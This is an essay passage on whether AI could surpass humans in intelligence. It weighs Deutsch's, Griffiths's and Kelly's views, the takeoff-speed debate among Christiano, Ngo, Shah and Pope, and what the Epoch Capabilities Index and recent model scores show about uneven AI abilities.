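The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, an AI might understand something sooner or keep more in memory, but it could not have an idea that people could never understand. In Bostrom's terms, speed and collective superintelligence would be possible, but quality superintelligence would not.

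Deutsch's view draws support from the computer science principle that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation another can, given enough memory and time. Kelly objects that no real computer has unlimited memory or time. Two systems that are equivalent in principle can therefore differ greatly in what they can compute before an answer is needed.

A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone very patient could work through every multiplication in a language model by hand and still have no idea why its answer was right. The principle about computers therefore doesn't establish Deutsch's claim about people.

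The model with one new capacity allows for AI that surpasses humans. Penn and colleagues think human reasoning only approximates a physical symbol system, so an AI could come closer to being one than humans do. An AI could also have a useful mechanism that humans lack, since the model doesn't imply that humans have all of them.

Even if Deutsch is right, AI could have an enormous advantage over people. A system that thought 1,000 times faster than a person would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours, and its owners could run thousands of copies. Nobody could keep up with it, even though it would differ from us only in degree by Macphail's definition.

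One test of Deutsch's view would be to see whether experts can understand an AI's most difficult results when given plenty of time and help. Succeeding every time would support his view. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the experts might have succeeded with more time.

### Minds with different limits

Griffiths suggests that AI may be neither ahead of us on our own scale nor a faster version of us, because it faces different problems. He traces much of human intelligence to three limits:

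| Human limit | How humans cope with it | Why machines may not need to |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn | We generalise from a few examples | They can have many lifetimes of experience |
| Computation | We break problems into parts and set subgoals | Engineers can add more computing power |
| Communication | We use language, teaching and writing | One machine's learning can be copied directly into another |

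The Rubik's cube shows how different limits can lead to different solutions. Computers have found the shortest solution to every scrambled cube, and none takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, but their methods are much easier to learn and remember because they have intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and fit in a short booklet.

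If Griffiths is right, machines should do best where data and computing power are plentiful, and people should keep an advantage where data is scarce. A machine could also surpass us at a task without having the ability we use for it. By Macphail's definition, that would be a difference in kind, even if the machine outperformed us on every test.

Griffiths's argument fits a Go program that learns from its own games better than it fits a language model. A language model learns from text in which people have already divided problems into parts and explained them, so it may pick up some of our solutions without sharing our limits. Griffiths also expects machines to become more like us when they have to learn quickly from limited data, as when adapting to a new user.

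### If there are several capacities

Kelly thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator is better than any of us at arithmetic, but neither is smarter than a person overall. On this view, AI will pass humans in one ability after another rather than all at once.

Kelly adds that no single AI will do everything better than we do, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions, because one system could eventually pass us in all of them. "Smarter than humans" would then have a clear meaning.

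Kelly supports the stronger claim by arguing that every design involves trade-offs, so a general mind can't match specialists at their own tasks. But it doesn't have to match specialists to surpass humans. Suppose a human divides 10 units of some resource equally among five abilities, and an AI divides 100. The human has 2 units for each ability and the AI has 20. A specialist that put all 100 units into one ability would beat the AI at that ability, but the AI would still beat the human at all five. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* also found Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing.

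Even if AI progresses unevenly, its practical usefulness could still increase suddenly. Many jobs require several abilities at once, so an AI that excels at all but one of them may be of little use until it acquires the last. It could then become useful for many jobs in a short time, even though none of its abilities had improved suddenly.

### Does the short step from apes to humans imply sudden progress?

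Yudkowsky and others have also used human evolution to argue that AI could improve very suddenly. *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* estimates that evolution took about 50 million years, and major changes to several brain structures, to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees. It took only about five million more, and very minor changes, to get from chimpanzees to humans. If small changes to an ape brain made such a difference, small changes to an AI might too.

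This argument doesn't fit the plain one-scale model well. If ability rises in proportion to some quantity in the brain, a small change to the brain should produce a small change in ability. Yudkowsky needs something like a threshold or a new mechanism to explain the large effect. We also can't infer how sudden the change was by comparing ourselves with living apes, because the intermediate species are extinct.

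Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a different explanation of the human case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He pointed out that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, make technology or accumulate culture. Simple changes that evolution was not selecting for might therefore have made them much better at these things. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so they should find such changes early, and usefulness should grow fairly steadily.

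Even the "slow takeoff" that Christiano expects is fast by ordinary standards. World economic output would double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year.

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, accepted that this was plausible but doubted both parts of it. Perhaps chimpanzees lack advanced culture because it isn't much use to an animal without near-human abilities of other kinds. He cited research on how reliably animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill will last on average for this many attempts, counting the one that fails:

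expected length = 1/(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.90, the skill lasts for 10 attempts, compared with 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Steady improvement in copying could therefore make culture abruptly more useful, whatever evolution was selecting for. A commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive.

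He also thought AI developers could overlook simple improvements for a long time. For example, researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version. If computing power keeps growing while people miss an important idea, the idea may cause a larger jump in capability when someone tries it. Developers can select only for what they can measure, which may not be what makes an AI most capable.

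Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to AI. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader noted that Christiano's argument seemed to need both claims to be true. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 15%. Ngo replied that he wasn't confident these were the right questions, and had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

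Another commenter, Rohin Shah, thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument. He compared evolution to a student who learns a lot of physics and then picks up abstract algebra unusually fast. The student's algebra improves suddenly because he hadn't been studying it, and we wouldn't call that an oversight. Shah said he would expect steady progress as long as developers kept choosing the most useful systems, even if they were no better than evolution at finding improvements.

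Shah responds well to the idea that developers have to be clever. But selecting for usefulness doesn't guarantee steady progress if an ability becomes useful only past a threshold, as copying might. Christiano's argument therefore removes one reason to infer sudden AI progress from human evolution, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth.

### Was the human leap cultural?

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that culture explains why humans advanced so quickly. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad jump in ability. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, while humans pass on part of what they learn.

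He gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.26 billion updates for each generation of natural selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances over 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable untapped resource. They already put most of their computing power into training a single large model, and each new model uses far more of it than the last. Saving everything that earlier models learned would help, but not by a factor of a billion.

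The estimate treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equal steps, so its figure is very rough. Chimpanzees also learn some skills from one another, so our ancestors probably didn't go from no culture to some. More importantly, apes raised in human homes had access to human culture and absorbed little of it, so something about individual minds must have changed too. Pope says that individual ability increased smoothly as brains grew, but this is one of the points on which the four models differ.

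Pope concludes that we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI progress at all. Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this "quite a leap". If a case stopped counting as evidence once we could explain it, we would have to throw out most historical comparisons. A commenter defending Pope's argument replied that evolution and AI progress have completely different causes, so we can learn nothing about one from the outcome of the other. That would be right if culture were the whole explanation. While we are unsure whether it is, human evolution is weak evidence that small changes can have large effects, and poor evidence about how quickly such effects will appear in AI.

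Pope thinks AI could also take off quickly in two other ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating noticeably around the time they contributed more than people, or they could seek out new training data. The first has apparently begun. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. If human and AI contributions simply add up, AI provides 0.9 units of progress for every unit that people would have made alone. That would put Anthropic close to the point where Pope expects progress to accelerate, though the real contributions are unlikely to be so easy to separate.

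### What a single index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the nearest thing AI has to a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 benchmarks (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at first scored 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a new record of 174. They say this is higher than the trend for reasoning models predicted, but caution that it is "just one data point".

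The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. It then expects the model's score on the benchmark to be:

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch can compare a model tested only on easy benchmarks with one tested only on hard benchmarks by using other models tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* calls this kind of work "an early attempt".

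Epoch set the index's scale by choosing scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for a version of GPT-5, so a score of 174 doesn't mean that a model is 16% more intelligent than GPT-5. The index compares AI models with one another, so we can't infer from a record score where humans would be on the scale.

A useful index also doesn't prove that there is one underlying ability. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age, so one number would predict both quite well, although neither causes the other. AI companies improve their models at mathematics, programming and many other things at the same time, so scores would rise together even if each depended on a separate mechanism. The formula would still produce a single *C* for each model, because one is built into it. The same problem arose with the general factor in people and apes.

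### Are current abilities uneven?

AI models show some reliable reversals, where one model is better at one ability and another model is better at a second. A single number for each model can't explain these. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

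Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues now put Astra at 169 and report a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. But that is the probability that Astra has the higher *C*, assuming each model has a single *C*, and a programmer could still reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

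Larger gaps appear in abilities that are harder to benchmark. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the record-breaking Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions. In scientific exercises that Mowshowitz describes, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet Anthropic itself reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the originality of a small change to existing work. In July 2026, Epoch introduced a complex board game to test whether AI improves with practice, and *The Epoch Brief* for that month said the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. Griffiths's argument would lead us to expect a human advantage here.

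So far, the record fits AI passing humans at different abilities at different times better than it fits AI passing them at everything at once. But a defender of the one-scale model could reply that companies have trained their AI systems more on mathematics and programming than on judgement, much as a bright student can be weak in a subject she hasn't studied. To test this, researchers could train a system to learn better from experience and see whether its scientific judgement also improved, without training that directly. If it did, that would suggest the two share an underlying ability. If every weakness had to be fixed separately, the model with several capacities would be more plausible.
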